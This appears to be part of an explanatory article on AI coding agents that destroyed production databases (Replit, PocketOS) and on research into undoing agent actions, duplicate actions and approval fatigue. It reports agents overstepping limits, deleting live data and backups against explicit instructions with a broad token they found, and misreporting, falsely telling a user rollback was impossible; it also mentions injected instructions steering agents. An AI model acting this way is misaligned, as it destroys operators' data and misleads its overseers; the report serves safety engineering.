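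Fortune describes the recovery as manual, which may only mean that Lemkin started the rollback himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes. Rollback was therefore still available, and the main obstacle was a false message from the program that had caused the damage. If Lemkin had believed the message, he might have started rebuilding the data by hand.

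Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. He said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on a program would not touch its live data. NDTV reports that he also pointed to backups that users can restore with one click, promised a mode in which the agent can only plan, and offered Lemkin a refund. Separating the databases is the most useful of these measures because it protects live data even when the user believes what the agent says.

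### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Jer Crane, describes how in April 2026 an AI agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took a single command and nine seconds. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

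The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. It nevertheless tried to clear the mismatch by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, that held the live database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

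*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's report by Abdelwahab, explains that the agent could do this because it found an API token on the user's machine that covered everything in the customer's Railway account. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that its setup process did not make the right choice obvious and steered people towards the broadest token.

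The agent also happened to use the only deletion route that had no undo. Railway kept a volume's data for 48 hours if a person deleted it through the website, but erased it immediately if a program deleted it through the API. Another customer lost a volume through the API on 13 April, less than two weeks before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgres volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated.

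According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed this design more than the model. He criticised Railway for letting one call erase a volume without confirmation and for keeping the backups on the same volume as the data. PocketOS started rebuilding what it could by hand. An entry in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The loss turned out to be temporary. Railway recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back.

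Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery. Railway keeps separate off-site backups against hardware failure and disasters, and it says the deletion only made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Either way, at least one copy survived because the agent's token could not delete it. PocketOS could not access that copy itself and needed Railway's staff to recover.

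Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it delays the deletion of backups too. Railway (2026) presents the change as protection against runaway scripts as well as agents. The delay would have spared PocketOS most of its outage, but it is too short if a deletion on a Friday afternoon goes unnoticed until Monday morning. It also covers only whole volumes, so an agent with the database's own password could still empty its tables. Cursor and Anthropic do not appear to have published accounts of their own.

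### Which of an agent's actions can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates an agent's context, or its memory of a task, from the changes it has made in the outside world. The operator can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but the paper counts an outside action as reversible only if some second action exactly cancels it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the whole earlier state, the agent or its user must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A log of the agent's actions may meet the first condition but not the others. For example, a user can delete a message posted in public, but people may already have read it.

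They then sorted 536 tools that agents can use, from 20 sets of tools, into five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | 333 |
| Restorable | Meets all three conditions | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 |
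| Irreversible | Reveals information or destroys something for good | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, only 15% are restorable and 57% are irreversible. The researchers drafted these labels with help from AI. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, he agreed with about half and judged 67 of the tools harder to undo than the draft labels indicated, so the table may be too optimistic. It also doesn't account for how often agents use each tool. An agent that mostly edits files in a saved project may rarely do anything irreversible.

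Rollback can itself do damage by erasing later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else then added to it, and the researchers restored the saved copy. This erased the other person's work in all eight trials. A method that merges the two sets of changes removed the agent's edit and kept the later work when the changes were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it stopped and left the choice to a person. A company that restored a whole database to undo one agent's mistake would also lose other people's later changes. Atlassian and Cloudflare faced this difficulty when they tried to restore some customers' settings without disturbing others'.

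### Actions that happen twice

Suppose an agent saves its progress, pays a supplier and then crashes. Its operator restores the saved progress, which contains no record of the payment, so the agent pays the supplier again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews several recent studies of this problem, reports that restoring a saved state can repeat outside actions unless the system records which ones it has already taken.

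*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a similar fault, using 12 office tasks such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. It ran each task in pairs. One run was normal, and in the other the service carried out the agent's request but its confirmation got lost, so the agent saw an error. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When they succeeded in the normal run, they succeeded in the paired faulty run only 46.7% of the time. Agents that just tried again produced a duplicate action, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of runs.

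Keeping a log on the agent's side barely helped, because the log could not show whether the service had completed the request. Labelling each request so that the service could recognise a repeat worked much better, but only three of the 12 services supported this. On those three, the agents always recovered and never duplicated anything. The main study used two small open models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers report the same gap between normal work and recovery in commercial models. A better model probably narrows the gap without closing it, because the agent cannot know whether a payment went through unless the service confirms it.

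Other systems hold external actions until they are safe to release. *Cordon* (2026) treats changes to local files as reversible, and delays, audits or compensates for messages, network requests and other visible actions. *Atomix* (2026) reports that irreversible actions leaked out in none of 500 test runs, compared with 200 of 500 when the test system saved its state and replayed the work after a fault. Holding an action back slows the agent down, but the action can still be cancelled while it waits.

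### How well undo has worked in practice

Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, searched for public reports of people using the recovery features of 38 agent products on real work, and found 128. The feature fully recovered the work in 19 reports, partly recovered it in 54 and failed in 45, and 10 were unclear. Rollback fully recovered the work in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved point did so in one of 27.

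A user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit by the agent and lost their own unsaved work with it. Kilo Code's undo feature reversed the main agent's edits but left those of its helper agents in place. Logs had the best record, with a full recovery in seven of 25 reports and no failures, because people could use them to work out what had happened and repair the damage themselves.

These figures are not failure rates, because in 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence was a complaint or bug report on GitHub, and people seldom file one when undo works. Language models also did the grading, though Hapuarachchi checked every label. The study does show that these features fail in ordinary use, and in similar ways across products.

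Three of the 12 research systems Hapuarachchi examined had tests of compensation, which means cancelling an outside action by taking another, such as refunding a payment. None of the 38 products offers it for actions an agent has taken. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, likewise calls rollback "the rarest capability".

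Undo is also useful to agents that repair systems. STRATUS, an agent that Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built to fix faults in cloud services, reverses a failed repair and then tries another. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two standard sets of test faults.

Even good agents leave many faults unrepaired. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the faults that researchers had planted in a live test system. On the newer test set *Incident-Arena* (2026), the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 60.0%. Ten models tried each incident three times, and in one incident only one of the 30 attempts succeeded. These tests mostly concern faults that the agents did not cause, but there is little reason to expect agents to do better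 with their own. Several companies report good results from repair agents on their live systems, though *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* notes that every such report comes from the company that built the agent.

### What agents change

People who realise they have made a mistake usually stop and ask for help. Abdelwahab argues that an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse while trying to fix the first error. He was defending a company whose API had just carried out the deletion, but the PocketOS agent did start by trying to fix a small problem. Agents also take more actions in a day than people do. If an agent makes mistakes at the same rate per action as a careful engineer but takes 20 times as many actions, it makes 20 times as many mistakes.

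Unlike a change that spreads in seconds, an agent's next command can wait for a person to approve it, but the volume of actions makes approval harder. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs of agents doing harmless tasks and found that the rules would have required approval 1,904 times. Of the 770 runs in which the agent had completed its task, only 119 (15%) would have finished without an approval request. People who face that many requests may stop reading them. Hapuarachchi describes a user of Google's Gemini CLI who chose "allow always" for a stuck installation and then watched the agent delete files across their home folders.

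Asking only about the most serious actions would have caused 1,087 interruptions. But in 29 other runs, where an attacker's hidden instructions had led the agent to do something harmful, this approach would have caught only nine of the harmful actions, while the stricter rules would have caught all 29. The stricter rules caught 11 of the 29 only because they treated anything read from the web as a possible source of such instructions, so that result may not carry over to other settings. The recorded runs also come from an older model.

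Ordinary scripts can do damage as quickly as agents. Atlassian's script deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes in 2022, and a script with PocketOS's token could have deleted the same volume as quickly as the agent did, because Railway's API had no way to distinguish between them. But a script's author decides beforehand which commands it will run, whereas the PocketOS agent chose to delete the volume when nobody at the company had asked for a deletion. An operator therefore cannot list in advance what an agent might do, and has to assume that it may use any permission it can find, including a token left on a developer's disk.

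An agent's change, like any other, can be reversed only if the recovery path is intact, and whether the agent can damage that path depends mostly on its credentials. If the same token can delete the data, delete the backups and cancel a 48-hour delay, the delay offers no protection. An operator can prevent this by giving the agent a token limited to its task and requiring a separate login, which the agent cannot find, to erase backups.
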